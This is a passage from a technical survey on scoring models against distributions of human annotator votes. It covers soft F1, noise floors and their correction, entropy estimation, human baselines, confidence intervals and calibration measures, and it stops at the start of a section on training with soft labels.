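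Kurniawan and colleagues tested which metrics match expert opinion by asking 18 practising lawyers to compare models' predictions. The models predicted which of 33 areas of law applied to texts from people seeking free legal help in Australia. About 5.5 lawyers had earlier labelled each text, with only modest agreement. For each comparison, a lawyer read a text, chose the relevant areas, then saw the predictions of two models trained by different methods and said which was more accurate, or answered "both" or "neither". About 1,200 comparisons on 445 texts gave each of 13 training methods a score, separately for two language models, the small RoBERTa and the much larger LLaMA 3 with 8 billion parameters. The table shows how each metric's values for the methods correlated with the lawyers' scores.

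| Metric | RoBERTa | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Soft micro F1 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary micro F1 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary macro F1 (average over areas of law) | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| Soft macro F1 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Jensen-Shannon score | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Entropy correlation | 0.34 | 0.13 |

Kurniawan and colleagues conclude that soft micro F1 and the Jensen-Shannon score are among the best metrics. They recommend reporting both, emphasising soft micro F1 when the score must be easy to understand. The evidence is weak. With RoBERTa, ordinary micro F1, which discards the disagreement, did almost as well as soft micro F1. With LLaMA, no correlation was statistically significant, and the highest, 0.54, had a p-value of 0.07. Kurniawan and colleagues acknowledge the limitation that each correlation rests on at most 13 points from a single dataset.

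The study measured which outputs lawyers preferred, which can differ from which outputs are closer to a population distribution. A lawyer who has just decided that a text concerns tenancy law will probably prefer the output that gives tenancy the higher probability, even if colleagues are divided. The lawyers saw only areas with a predicted probability above 10%, so they could not react to differences among small probabilities, where the log score is most sensitive. Kurniawan and colleagues left out cross-entropy and Kullback-Leibler divergence because they expected both to correlate closely with the measures they kept, and their six metrics did not include the Brier score either. The study therefore provides no evidence against proper scores, but it does suggest that soft scores can agree with expert preferences, at least for the smaller model.

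### The panel's votes as the target

All these measures compare a prediction with the votes of a particular panel, so one could object that the evaluation is circular. If a model was trained on that panel's votes, a good score might only show that it has learned to imitate the panel.

The usual reply is that the model has to predict votes it has never seen. Kohli tested this in two ways on ChaosNLI. First, the test items were separate from the training items, so the model could not have memorised their votes. Second, Kohli retrained the models on the votes of 80 of the 100 annotators and scored them against the other 20, and all the conclusions held. One of Kohli's measures was Kullback-Leibler divergence, which the models trained on distributions were trained to minimise. This could have given them an advantage over the others, so Kohli also reported squared Euclidean distance and entropy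 correlation, which no model was trained to optimise.

In LeWiDi 2025, the test items were new, but every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data. Leonardelli and colleagues note that the results therefore don't show how well the systems would predict the judgements of new people.

The reply also depends on the distance. A model has no information about how five particular people voted on a new item, but it can learn that five votes are often unanimous. Predicting that unanimity improves its score under Manhattan distance, so a good score on unseen items may reflect what the model has learned about small panels rather than about the population. This strategy doesn't help under a k-proper divergence, because no prediction has a lower expected score than g, even though g never appears in the data.

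## Measurement error from having few annotators

Even a prediction that equals the population distribution g usually differs from the observed distribution ĝ. Suppose a population divides evenly on whether a remark is offensive, a model predicts 50%, and five people vote. Five votes can't split evenly, so the total variation distance between the prediction and ĝ is 0.1 for a three-to-two vote (probability 62.5%), 0.3 for a four-to-one vote (31.25%) and 0.5 for a unanimous one (6.25%). The average distance is 0.1875.

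This average is the noise floor, the expected score of a perfect prediction. If everyone in the population agrees, the votes always match the prediction and the floor is zero. More categories raise the floor. For an even three-way split and five votes, it is 0.26. An average distance of 0.15 could therefore come from an excellent model on divisive items or a poor model on clear ones, which makes scores on items with high and low agreement harder to compare.

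The next table gives the floor for an evenly split yes-or-no item.

| Votes per item | Total variation | Squared Euclidean | Kullback-Leibler, KL(ĝ‖f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

Subtracting the floor from a model's score doesn't work for total variation distance, because noise adds less to the score of a bad prediction than to that of a good one. With five votes and an evenly split population, a prediction of 50% has an expected distance of 0.19 from the votes and a true distance of 0 from g. For a prediction of 70%, the two distances are 0.25 and 0.20. For a prediction of 100%, both are 0.50. The noise therefore adds 0.19, 0.05 and 0 to the three scores.

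### An unbiased squared distance

Squared distance behaves better. For each category, the gap between prediction and votes has two parts:

f(c) − ĝ(c) = (f(c) − g(c)) − (ĝ(c) − g(c)).

The first part is the model's error and the second is chance. Squaring the gap gives the square of each part and a cross term. The cross term averages zero, because ĝ(c) equals g(c) on average. The square of the chance part averages g(c)(1 − g(c))/k, the variance of a share among k independent votes. Adding up the categories gives

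E Σ (f(c) − ĝ(c))² = Σ (f(c) − g(c))² + Σ g(c)(1 − g(c))/k.

The last term is the noise floor, and it is the same for every prediction. It depends on the unknown g, and putting ĝ in its place gives too low a value, because a few votes tend to agree more than the population does. On average, ĝ(c)(1 − ĝ(c)) is only (k − 1)/k times g(c)(1 − g(c)). Dividing by k − 1 instead of k makes up for this exactly, so

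Σ (f(c) − ĝ(c))² − Σ ĝ(c)(1 − ĝ(c))/(k − 1)

is an unbiased estimate of the squared distance between f and g.

For the parachute pair, the prediction (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) has a squared distance of 0.02 from the original five votes. The correction is 0.12, so the estimate is −0.10. The estimate for a single item can be negative even though the true squared distance can't. Researchers should keep these negative values, because replacing them with zero would make the average over many items too high. The same prediction also has a squared distance of 0.02 from the later 100 votes, but the correction is only 0.005, so the estimate is 0.015.

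With one vote, the correction becomes zero divided by zero. The corrected distance also equals

Σ f(c)² − 2 Σ f(c)ĝ(c) + (share of pairs of votes that agree),

and a single vote has no partner to agree or disagree with. One "offensive" vote looks the same whether the population is unanimous or evenly divided. Two votes per item are enough for an unbiased estimate, though a noisy one.

Like the entropy term, the correction doesn't change the ranking of models, but it makes their scores interpretable. For yes-or-no judgements, a corrected average of 0.02 corresponds to a typical error of 10 percentage points, whether the items had three votes or 50. The same correction applies to the Cramér distance for ordinal ratings, with cumulative shares in place of individual shares.

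### Entropy and Kullback-Leibler divergence

The propriety proof by Thorarinsdottir and colleagues also yields the noise floor for every divergence that comes from a proper score. This floor is the entropy term of the population distribution minus the average entropy term of the votes. For Kullback-Leibler divergence, that means H(g) minus the average of H(ĝ). When 90% of a population would call a remark offensive and five people vote, the floor is 0.325 − 0.219, or 0.106.

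To remove this floor, researchers would need an unbiased estimate of H(g), but every formula that uses a fixed number of votes is biased for some populations. The probability of any particular set of k votes is a product of k shares, so the expected value of anything calculated from those votes is a polynomial in the shares, of degree at most k. Two votes are enough for the squared distance because it requires only Σ g(c)², which has degree two. Entropy contains logarithms, which no polynomial matches exactly.

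The simplest estimate, H(ĝ), is too low on average. With one vote it is always zero. Miller showed in 1955 that the shortfall is roughly (C − 1)/(2k) in natural logarithms, where C is the number of categories that the population uses. The Miller-Madow correction adds this amount back, but counts only the categories that received a vote:

H(ĝ) + (m − 1)/(2k), where m is the number of categories with at least one vote.

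With five votes and an even yes-or-no split, the true entropy is 0.69, and the correction raises the average estimate from 0.58 to 0.67. With a 90/10 split, the true entropy is 0.33, but the correction raises the average estimate only from 0.22 to 0.26, because in most samples all five people agree, so m is 1 and the correction adds nothing.

The shortfall in measured entropy grows with the number of categories. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, puts it at about one bit when three annotators label a text and there are five to ten possible emotions. The entropy of three votes is at most 1.58 bits, while that of five equally popular emotions is 2.32 bits. Researchers who only need some measure of spread can instead use the share of pairs of votes that disagree, which is unbiased with two or more votes.

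### Human baselines

To put a model's distance in perspective, researchers often split the annotators into two groups at random and measure the distance between the groups. Chance affects both sides of this comparison. For groups of a and b people, the expected squared distance is

Σ g(c)(1 − g(c)) × (1/a + 1/b).

With four annotators split into two pairs, this is four times the noise floor of a perfect prediction scored against all four votes. On an evenly split yes-or-no item, the total variation distance between two halves of a panel is exactly twice the floor for the whole panel (0.375 against 0.1875 for four annotators, and 0.08 against 0.04 for 100). A model that matches the human baseline can therefore be far from g, especially if the groups are small.

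*LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* gives a full set of such comparisons. Four or five trained student assistants labelled each statement's stance towards migrants with either four broad labels (solidarity, anti-solidarity, mixed or none) or ten finer ones. The comparison covers statements with at least three human votes. Each single model put all its probability on one label, while the ensemble used the vote shares of three models as its prediction. The human baseline is an average over ten random splits of the annotators, and the random baseline shuffles model predictions among the statements.

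| Total variation distance | Ten labels | Four labels |
|---|---|---|
| Between two groups of annotators | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Three-model ensemble and annotators | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 and annotators | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| The ensemble's members and annotators | 0.57 to 0.59 | 0.36 to 0.42 |
| Shuffled predictions and annotators | 0.75 | 0.59 |

On ten labels, the ensemble covers 87% of the distance from the shuffled baseline to the human one, and the study concludes that strong models reproduce human-like patterns of disagreement. On four labels, it covers only 68%. Even the 87% overstates the ensemble's performance. With at most five annotators, the smaller group in any split has one or two people, so much of the 0.45 is sampling noise. The ensemble also had an advantage over its members, because the total variation distance of an averaged prediction can't exceed the members' average distance.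 Still, it beat its best member by 0.08 on ten labels, which averaging alone does not guarantee.

A fairer test scores the model and one group of annotators against the same second group. The noise in the second group's votes then affects both equally. Under squared distance, the model beats a group of a people, on average, if

Σ (f(c) − g(c))² < Σ g(c)(1 − g(c))/a.

A model's accuracy can be expressed as the number of annotators who would predict new votes equally well. On evenly split yes-or-no items, a model that is always 20 percentage points off does about as well as six annotators. An error of 10 points matches 25 annotators, and an error of 5 points matches 100. "Better than a human" is a weak standard here, because even a model that predicts 100% for an evenly split item does as well as one annotator.

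### Ceilings on predictability

Disagreement also limits how often a model can match the label of a randomly chosen annotator. The lowest possible error rate on an item is 1 − max g(c), which is 30% for a 70/30 split. Some researchers compare a classifier's error with the average of this limit over all items, to see whether there is room for improvement. Estimates of the limit from a few votes are too low on average, because the largest share in a small sample tends to exceed the largest share in the population. For an even yes-or-no split, the true limit is 50%, but three votes give an average estimate of 25%.

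Inoshita examined how much having few annotators matters for GoEmotions, a collection of about 58,000 Reddit comments with an average of 3.41 annotators each. With the emotions grouped into seven categories, the estimated lowest possible error was 25.8% without correction and 39.1% using the NSB method, a Bayesian way of estimating entropy from small samples. A widely available classifier had an error rate of 38.8%, which leaves plenty of room to improve if the uncorrected estimate is right, but none if the NSB estimate is.

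Inoshita's main estimator falls between these two approaches. It uses all the comments to estimate which distributions of emotions are common, then combines that estimate with the few votes on each comment. A unanimous vote of three then counts as weaker evidence of consensus if people disagree about many comments in the collection. To avoid circularity, Inoshita estimated the limit from one part of each comment's annotators and scored the classifier on the rest. Inoshita also estimated how often annotators answer carelessly and removed that part of the disagreement.

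Depending on these choices, estimates of the unavoidable share of the classifier's error ranged from 38% to 103%. A share above 100% is impossible, so it indicates a problem such as an overestimated limit or test labels that leaked into training. Inoshita claims only that at least about 33% of the error is unavoidable, which holds under the most cautious choices. The same cautious method gave 41% for a classifier of offensive language and 36% for one of irony, while the main estimator gave 64% and 67%.

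The 33% is a safe but probably loose lower bound. Splitting three annotators leaves two for estimating the limit, and two votes on an evenly split yes-or-no item give an average estimate of 25% when the truth is 50%. Removing supposed carelessness lowers the figure further, and Inoshita acknowledges that this effect can't be fully separated from sampling bias with so few votes. More annotators seem to help. The estimates were about 0.05 apart on a dataset with 8.5 annotators per text and 0.10 apart on GoEmotions with four categories, though the datasets also differ in other ways.

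These limits apply to single labels, not to predicted distributions, which can match g exactly.

### More items or more votes

When researchers compare two models on a fixed budget, they can collect one vote on each of 1,000 items or 100 votes on each of ten. For proper scores, a short calculation settles the choice. Let v be the variance between items in the expected score difference between the models, and let w be the variance that individual votes add within an item. With N items and k independent votes per item, the average difference has variance

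(v + w/k)/N.

If the total number of votes, B = Nk, is fixed, this variance equals (kv + w)/B, which is lowest at k = 1. For example, with v = 0.01, w = 0.09 and B = 1,000, the standard error is 0.010 for 1,000 items with one vote each, 0.014 for 100 items with ten votes each, and 0.033 for ten items with 100 votes each. This is because another vote on the same item reduces only the error from noise in individual votes, while a vote on a new item also reduces the error from differences between items.

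If preparing an item costs r times as much as a vote, the best number of votes per item is instead √(rw/v). In the example, this is nine or ten votes when r = 10.

Simulations have led other researchers to recommend many more votes. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, fitted a simulator to five sets of human judgements, including ratings of toxic comments and of chatbot safety. For each simulated item, they drew K human votes from a population distribution. Model A gave K answers drawn from the same distribution, while model B's answers came from a version mixed with noise. They looked for the smallest total number of votes at which a significance test could tell the two models apart, trying totals from 100 to 50,000 with up to 500 votes per item.

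With 30% noise, accuracy against the majority label usually did best with one or two votes per item, while total variation distance did best with many. On the toxicity data, total variation distance needed 1,000 votes at 120 per item, and accuracy needed 2,500 at one per item. Based on these results, Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, recommend adding items to measure agreement with the majority and adding annotators to capture the range of opinion. They also advise planning for more than ten annotators per item to get reliable results.

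That advice doesn't carry over directly to models that output probabilities. In the simulation, each model's distribution is a sample of K answers, so a larger K also removes noise from the models. Pandita and colleagues state that their simulator does not cover models with soft labels. A budget of 1,000 votes at 120 per item also covers only about eight comments. Eight may be enough when model A is perfect on every item, but real models do well on some kinds of comment and badly on others, and eight comments can't represent every kind. The best number of votes per item also changed when the aim was a narrow confidence interval instead of a low p-value. In the same simulations, five to seven votes per item gave the narrowest intervals for total variation distance on the toxicity and safety data.

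*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) used a similar simulator for numerical ratings. Distinguishing two models by the absolute error of their average ratings took at least 25 annotators on each of 1,000 items, or 25,000 votes in total. A metric that only counts the items on which each model is closer to the human ratings did better with more items and fewer votes on each. The total is far more than 1,000 votes partly because the models were more alike, so neither number is a general rule. In these simulations too, each model gave as many sampled answers as there were human votes.

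The choice of distance matters more than the number of items or the number of votes per item. Two or three votes on each of many items are enough to estimate the corrected squared distance, but only more votes per item reduce the bias in total variation distance.

### Confidence intervals

The calculation above assumes independent votes, but most annotators judge many items. If a strict annotator judges every item in a test set, their strictness shifts all the scores, and adding items doesn't average it out. Suppose the score difference between two models varies from annotator to annotator with a standard deviation of 0.05. Five annotators who judge every item then contribute 0.022 to the standard error, whether the test set has 500 items or 50,000.

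The usual way to obtain a confidence interval is the bootstrap. Researchers draw a new test set at random from the old one, with replacement, recalculate the score difference, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval. Both models must face the same redrawn data each time, so that the noise they share cancels out. The right way to redraw depends on who judged what:

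- If each annotator judged only one item, researchers can redraw whole items with their votes attached. The differences between items already include the noise in the votes.
- If every annotator judged every item, they should redraw items and annotators separately and keep the votes where the two meet. Homan and colleagues mention this method under the name pigeonhole bootstrap, from a 2007 paper by Owen. It counts the noise in individual votes about three times, so its intervals are somewhat too wide, but this part is small in a large table of votes.
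- If groups of annotators each judged a batch of items, whole batches are the independent units, and researchers should redraw those first.

In their 2026 work on multi-level annotator modelling, Pandita and colleagues measured the effect of ignoring annotators' identities, using real votes instead of fitted distributions. In one dataset, DICES, 123 people each rated all 350 chatbot conversations for safety. In another, people rated 107,620 social media comments for toxicity in batches of 20. The researchers resampled these data separately to produce the simulated human votes and model A's answers. For model B's answers, they resampled the data again and replaced a fraction at random.

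On DICES, they compared tracking annotators, by redrawing items and annotators separately, with ignoring who cast each vote, by redrawing votes within each item as if they came from unrelated people. With 30% of model B's answers replaced and a budget of 5,000 votes, the p-value for accuracy was 0.045 with tracking and 0.019 without. For Jensen-Shannon distance at 1,000 votes, it was 0.037 with tracking and 0.026 without, and the best number of votes per item was 100 instead of 40. With 20% replaced, accuracy reached significance at 25,000 votes without tracking, but did not reach it within 50,000 with tracking.

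On the toxicity data, taking the batches into account raised the smallest sufficient number of votes from 500 to 2,500 for accuracy, and from 500 to 1,000 for Jensen-Shannon distance. The exact numbers depend on the artificial noise in model B, and redrawing 100 votes from a handful of real ones adds no new opinions. But the effect appeared on both datasets, in the direction the theory predicts. Tests that ignore annotators' habits make differences between models look more certain than they are.

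Redrawing votes adds a second noise floor to every squared distance, because the redrawn votes scatter around ĝ in the same way that ĝ scatters around g. This extra floor cancels on average in the difference between two models under a proper score, but it makes the interval for a single model's distance too high. Researchers can still use the spread of the distances computed from the redrawn votes as a standard error, and centre the interval on the corrected estimate from the original votes.

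Many released datasets have no annotator identifiers, which makes it impossible to redraw annotators. Others have very few annotators to redraw, such as the four in VariErr NLI. A better design spreads the same number of votes over more people. If 100 annotators shared the work in the earlier example, their contribution to the standard error would fall from 0.022 to 0.005.

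## Calibration and the ranking of items by disagreement

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance of rain. For classifiers, researchers usually apply this idea to the model's confidence, meaning the highest probability in its output. A calibrated classifier is right on 70% of the items where its confidence is 70%, and likewise at every other level. To check this, researchers sort the predictions into bins, such as 0.6 to 0.7, and compare averages. The expected calibration error is

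ECE = Σ (n_b/N) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where bin b holds n_b of the N items, accuracy_b is its share of correct answers and confidence_b is its average confidence. Lower is better.

"Correct" normally means matching the majority label. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) point out in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that a perfect prediction of g then looks badly calibrated. Suppose a population splits 62/25/13 and a model predicts exactly that. The model's top label matches the majority label, so its answer counts as correct, but its confidence is only 0.62. Over many such items, its accuracy would be 100% and it would appear underconfident by 38 percentage points. The next table shows four items on which the model predicts g exactly.

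| Population distribution and prediction | Confidence | Accuracy against the majority label | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.62, 0.25, 0.13) | 0.62 | 1 | 0.38 |
| (0.07, 0.93, 0) | 0.93 | 1 | 0.07 |
| (0.10, 0.20, 0.70) | 0.70 | 1 | 0.30 |
| (0.55, 0.45, 0) | 0.55 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.70 | 1 | 0.30 |

All the gaps have the same sign, so the ECE is 0.30 however the bins are drawn. In general, a perfect prediction of g has an ECE equal to the average share of people who disagree with the majority. A model that puts 100% on every majority label has an ECE of zero.

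Baan and colleagues demonstrated this on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI. When they used the 100 votes themselves as the prediction, the ECE was 0.25. RoBERTa, trained on SNLI in the ordinary way, had an ECE of 0.14, so it seemed better calibrated than the votes.

Baan and colleagues then applied temperature scaling, a common way to improve calibration that divides all of a classifier's scores by one number T before the softmax. With T = 2, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 instead of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The best temperature cut RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average total variation distance between its predictions and the votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Scaling produced fewer very bad predictions but also fewer nearly perfect ones. Baan and colleagues chose T on the test items to see the most that temperature scaling could achieve, so these results make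 it look better than it would in normal use.

### Comparing each prediction with its votes

Baan and colleagues propose comparing f with ĝ on each item instead of using the majority label. They use three measures: the total variation distance, the difference in entropy H(f) − H(ĝ), and whether f and ĝ put the categories in the same order. Here is how some wrong predictions score on these measures for an item with a 62/25/13 split.

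| Prediction | Total variation distance | Difference in entropy | Same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.13, 0.25, 0.62) | 0.49 | 0 | no |
| (0.72, 0.15, 0.13) | 0.10 | −0.12 | yes |
| (0.52, 0.35, 0.13) | 0.10 | +0.06 | yes |
| (0.35, 0.33, 0.32) | 0.27 | +0.19 | yes |
| (0.95, 0.04, 0.01) | 0.33 | −0.68 | yes |

The entropy difference can't detect the first error, because it doesn't depend on which category has which share. But a negative value shows that the prediction is too certain, which the distance can't show. For RoBERTa, the average difference was −0.26 before temperature scaling and +0.12 after it, so scaling had made the model less certain than people were. Matching the order is stricter than matching the majority label (RoBERTa matched the order 62% of the time and the majority label 74%), but it doesn't measure whether the shares are the right size.

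All three measures need many votes. With five votes, even a perfect prediction tends to have a positive entropy difference, because a small sample understates entropy. Baan and colleagues don't specify how to handle ties in the order. Five votes from a 62/25/13 population reproduce the right order without ties only 33% of the time, so a perfect model would fail on most such items. Total variation distance, their distance measure, is also not a proper scoring rule, although they call it one. With ChaosNLI's 100 votes per item, this hardly affects the results.

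Using 20 of each item's 100 votes to predict all 100 shows what a realistic best model would look like. Two such samples had almost the same distribution of errors across items, while RoBERTa's errors reached much higher values, with or without temperature scaling. This standard is slightly too strict, because the 20 votes are among the 100 they predict.

### Calibration against annotators' votes

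Another solution keeps the ECE but changes what counts as correct. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, draw one label per item at random from the annotators' votes, compute the ECE against these labels with 15 bins, and average the result over 100 sets of draws. On an item that splits 62/25/13, the top label matches the drawn label 62% of the time, which equals the confidence of a model that predicts the split correctly.

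The first comparison of the two versions of ECE used simulated data with three groups of points. Annotators all agreed on the points in two groups and split 70/30 on every point in the third. Temperature scaling fitted to the majority labels lowered the ordinary ECE from 3.25% to 1.11% but raised the ECE against drawn labels from 6.26% to 9.64%. The fitted temperature of 0.62 made the model more certain, although it was already too certain about the divided group.

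The same mismatch appeared on real votes. For a large version of RoBERTa on ChaosNLI, the ECE against drawn labels was 27.8% without adjustment, 10.6% with a temperature fitted to majority labels and 3.2% with one fitted to the vote shares. Fitting the temperature to a single random vote per item worked just as well, at 2.8%, as the theory of the log score predicts. Across eight combinations of dataset and model, fitting to single votes and fitting to vote shares gave results within 0.6 percentage points of each other. Four of the eight combinations used skin images with simulated dermatologists, whose disagreement depended on the diagnosis, not the individual image.

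Even a perfectly calibrated model would score above zero by chance, because the ECE takes absolute values before the averaging over draws. On the ChaosNLI test set, which had about 1,560 items, such a model would score about 2.7% if its confidences were spread evenly over the possible range. The best methods all scored close to 3%, so their order means little, but 10.6% is clearly more than chance alone would produce.

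Errors can also cancel within a bin. On ChaosNLI, with the temperature fitted to majority labels, the model's confidence differed from the share of annotators who chose its top label by an average of 19 to 25 percentage points per item, depending on how much people disagreed. This is about twice the corresponding ECE.

Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, proposes a similar measure for yes-or-no judgements that needs no random draws:

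SMECE = Σ (n_b/N) |f_b − ĝ_b|,

where f_b is the average predicted share in bin b and ĝ_b is the average observed share. Using all the votes at once avoids the extra noise from drawing labels.

Leznik compared the ordinary ECE with SMECE on simulated items for which the true probability of "yes" rises smoothly with an input x. One model predicted the true probabilities and another exaggerated them. The ordinary ECE was 0.115 for the correct model and 0.039 for the exaggerated one, where lower is better, and the correct model's figure stayed the same from 500 items to 10,000. SMECE was 0 for the correct model and 0.077 for the exaggerated one. When the true probabilities were mostly close to 50%, the ordinary ECE ranked pairs of models correctly only 40% of the time, compared with 90% for SMECE.

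These failures come from the labels, not from the ECE formula. Leznik labelled an item "yes" whenever its true probability was at least 50%, which is the majority label, so the correct model's ECE of 0.115 is just the average minority share in the simulation. If labels were instead drawn at random according to the true probabilities, the correct model's ECE would approach zero as items accumulate, as Leznik acknowledges. Leznik also argues that a drawn label favours a prediction of 0.99 over a correct prediction of 0.51, but this is wrong for a bin with many items. About 51% of the drawn labels would be "yes", so the gap would be close to zero for the correct prediction and about 0.48 for the other.

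### Entropy correlation

Someone running a website may only need to know which comments will divide readers, for example to decide where to collect more votes. Entropy correlation measures how well predictions identify these comments. Researchers calculate the entropy of the prediction and of the votes for each item, then correlate the two across items. Plank credits the measure to a 2020 paper by Uma and others, who used Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line. Recent studies, including the one by Riedler and colleagues, often use Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 whenever the two orders are identical.

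Some studies use the model's confidence instead of its entropy. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* computes both. The two measures rank items in the same order of uncertainty when there are two categories, but can differ when there are three. For example, a prediction of (0.5, 0.5, 0) is more uncertain than (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) by confidence, but less uncertain by entropy.

A model can rank items perfectly or be perfectly calibrated and still predict poorly overall. Suppose that four remarks draw objections from 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of a population. The table gives the results for five models, using ten bins for SMECE and the true shares instead of votes. The last column is the average of (f − g)², which is the excess over the best possible Brier score.

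| Predicted shares | Rank correlation of entropies | SMECE | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.300 |
| 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.050 |
| 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | undefined | 0 | 0.013 |
| 0.73, 0.74, 0.76, 0.77 | −1 | 0 | 0.016 |

The second model gets every majority wrong and the third greatly understates every minority, but both rank the remarks perfectly by disagreement. The fourth gives every remark the same distribution and is perfectly calibrated, since calibration corresponds to the reliability term of the Brier decomposition and does not measure resolution. The fifth is also calibrated but ranks the remarks in reverse order. Entropy correlation does not depend on which label is most common, which may help explain why it matched the lawyers' preferences so poorly.

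Having few votes per item also limits how high the correlation can go. Suppose half of the items split 90/10 and half split 60/40, and five people judge each one. A model that predicts g exactly would have a Pearson correlation of only about 0.59 with the entropies of the votes.

Noise in the training votes also matters. Kohli trained NLI models on different numbers of votes per item and measured how much of the improvement from 100 votes each number achieved. Three votes achieved 81% of the improvement in Kullback-Leibler divergence but only 51% of the improvement in entropy correlation. Twenty votes achieved 89% of the improvement in entropy correlation. One likely reason for the lower figure with three votes is that they have only three possible entropies, for a unanimous vote, a two-to-one split and three different answers.

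### Predicting the amount of disagreement

A model can predict disagreement directly instead of deriving it from a predicted distribution. *CoMeDi Shared Task* (Schlechtweg, Choppa and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 competition in which participants had to predict how much annotators disagreed about the meaning of a word. Annotators had read two sentences containing the same word and rated how closely related its meanings were, from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (identical). For example, three annotators might rate "her little arm" and "an arm of the sea" as 2, 3 and 2. Disagreement is the average absolute difference between ratings over all pairs of annotators, in this case (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67. Unlike entropy, this measure depends on how far apart the ratings are.

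The organisers scored the predictions by Spearman's correlation because they considered the exact amounts of disagreement hard to interpret. *Proceedings of CoMeDi* (2025) reports that the winning team averaged 0.23 over seven languages. The best results were 0.54 for Chinese and only 0.08 for English. In the competition's other task, predicting the median rating, the winner scored 0.66 on an agreement measure whose maximum is 1. The test words did not occur in the training data, which made both tasks harder.

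Noisy targets probably contributed to the low scores, since the average number of annotators per item ranged from 2.0 in Chinese to 3.8 in Russian. The organisers suspect that uneven numbers within a language lowered the scores further, because the largest possible disagreement, measured as the average difference between pairs of judgements, is 3 with two annotators but 2 with three. They suggest normalising the measure. However, dividing by the largest possible value would make the expected disagreement depend on the number of annotators. Without the division, the expected value is the same for any number, and only the noise and range change.

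A good prediction of how much raters disagree does not determine what ratings they gave, because ratings of 1, 1, 2 and 2 have the same disagreement as 3, 3, 4 and 4.

### Locating disagreement and measuring its depth

Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*, group the measures by the question each one answers. An enthymeme is an argument that leaves a premise or conclusion unstated. Five annotators had judged whether each of 1,482 tweets about vaccination or immigration contained one. The study, from October 2026, separates three questions:

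- **Where** is the disagreement? The rank correlation between the model's uncertainty and the entropy of the votes addresses this.
- How accurate is its **depth**? Manhattan distance and cross-entropy compare the predicted share with the observed one.
- Is the model **calibrated**? A soft ECE compares predictions with vote shares. "Consensus separation" is the average prediction for tweets with five "yes" votes minus the average for tweets with none.

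The study compared a model trained on majority labels, one trained on vote shares, and one that predicts a distribution over the number of "yes" votes.

| Measure | Majority labels | Vote shares | Vote counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 against majority labels (higher is better) | 0.627 | 0.671 | 0.675 |
| Where: rank correlation (higher) | 0.058 | 0.172 | 0.282 |
| Depth: Manhattan distance (lower) | 0.339 | 0.323 | 0.282 |
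| Depth: cross-entropy (lower) | 0.674 | 0.597 | 0.584 |
| Calibration: soft ECE (lower) | 0.083 | 0.114 | 0.017 |
| Calibration: consensus separation (higher) | 0.313 | 0.188 | 0.286 |

The last two models have almost the same F1 score, but the vote-count model does better on every other measure. The majority-label model is the best at separating the unanimous tweets but can barely identify the contested ones.

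The evidence on location is limited, as most of the figures come from 148 test tweets. On the 1,334 development tweets, the vote-count model's advantage in rank correlation was smaller (0.209 against 0.172), and 15 contested tweets accounted for all of it. The vote-share model had given these tweets a median probability of 0.59, and the vote-count model 0.51. Both values are close to a two-to-three or three-to-two split, but the small difference between them changed the tweets' ranks.

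Pastor and Oostdijk report several measures because a model that always predicts about 50% gets good depth scores on contested tweets without any information about them. They expect such a model to score badly on the other two groups of measures. But its soft ECE may still be good, since a model that predicts the overall share of "yes" votes for every tweet has a soft ECE of zero, the best possible score. That model's consensus separation would also be zero, which is a bad score.

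### Diagnosis and model selection

These measures help explain why a model has a poor proper score. If its entropy is too low on most items, a higher temperature may remove much of the error. If it is calibrated but has a low entropy correlation, its predictions need better information about which items divide people. Changing the temperature can't supply that, and for yes-or-no judgements it never changes the order of the items' entropies. If the entropy correlation is high but many predicted majorities are wrong, the model's entropies probably identify the contested items, but its predictions favour the wrong answer.

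Choosing a model by one of these measures is riskier, because some wrong predictions get the best possible value for calibration, entropy differences, category order and entropy correlation, even with unlimited votes. When votes are few, a wrong prediction can also have the best total variation distance on average. Only the correct prediction gets the best average value of a strictly proper score, however many votes there are.

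The two approaches have ranked models differently in published results. In the enthymeme study, the majority-label model had a better soft ECE than the vote-share model but a worse cross-entropy. Tao and colleagues also tested a method that replaces a model's confidence with the average share of annotators who chose the top label at similar confidence levels. On ChaosNLI, it gave the large RoBERTa an ECE of 2.7% against drawn labels, compared with 10.6% for temperature scaling on majority labels. But its Brier score (0.549 against 0.537) and log score (0.934 against 0.886) were worse.

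## Training a model on rating distributions

Most classifiers already train by minimising the log score, which is strictly proper. To train one on distributions, researchers only have to change the target from the majority label to the observed distribution ĝ. The loss for an item is then −Σ ĝ(c) log f(c), the cross-entropy on its soft label. Instead of averaging the votes into ĝ, they can also treat each vote as a separate training example. The parachute pair, with three original votes for entailment and two for neutral, would then appear in the training data five times, three times with the hard label (1, 0, 0) and twice with (0, 1, 0).

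### Soft labels and separate votes

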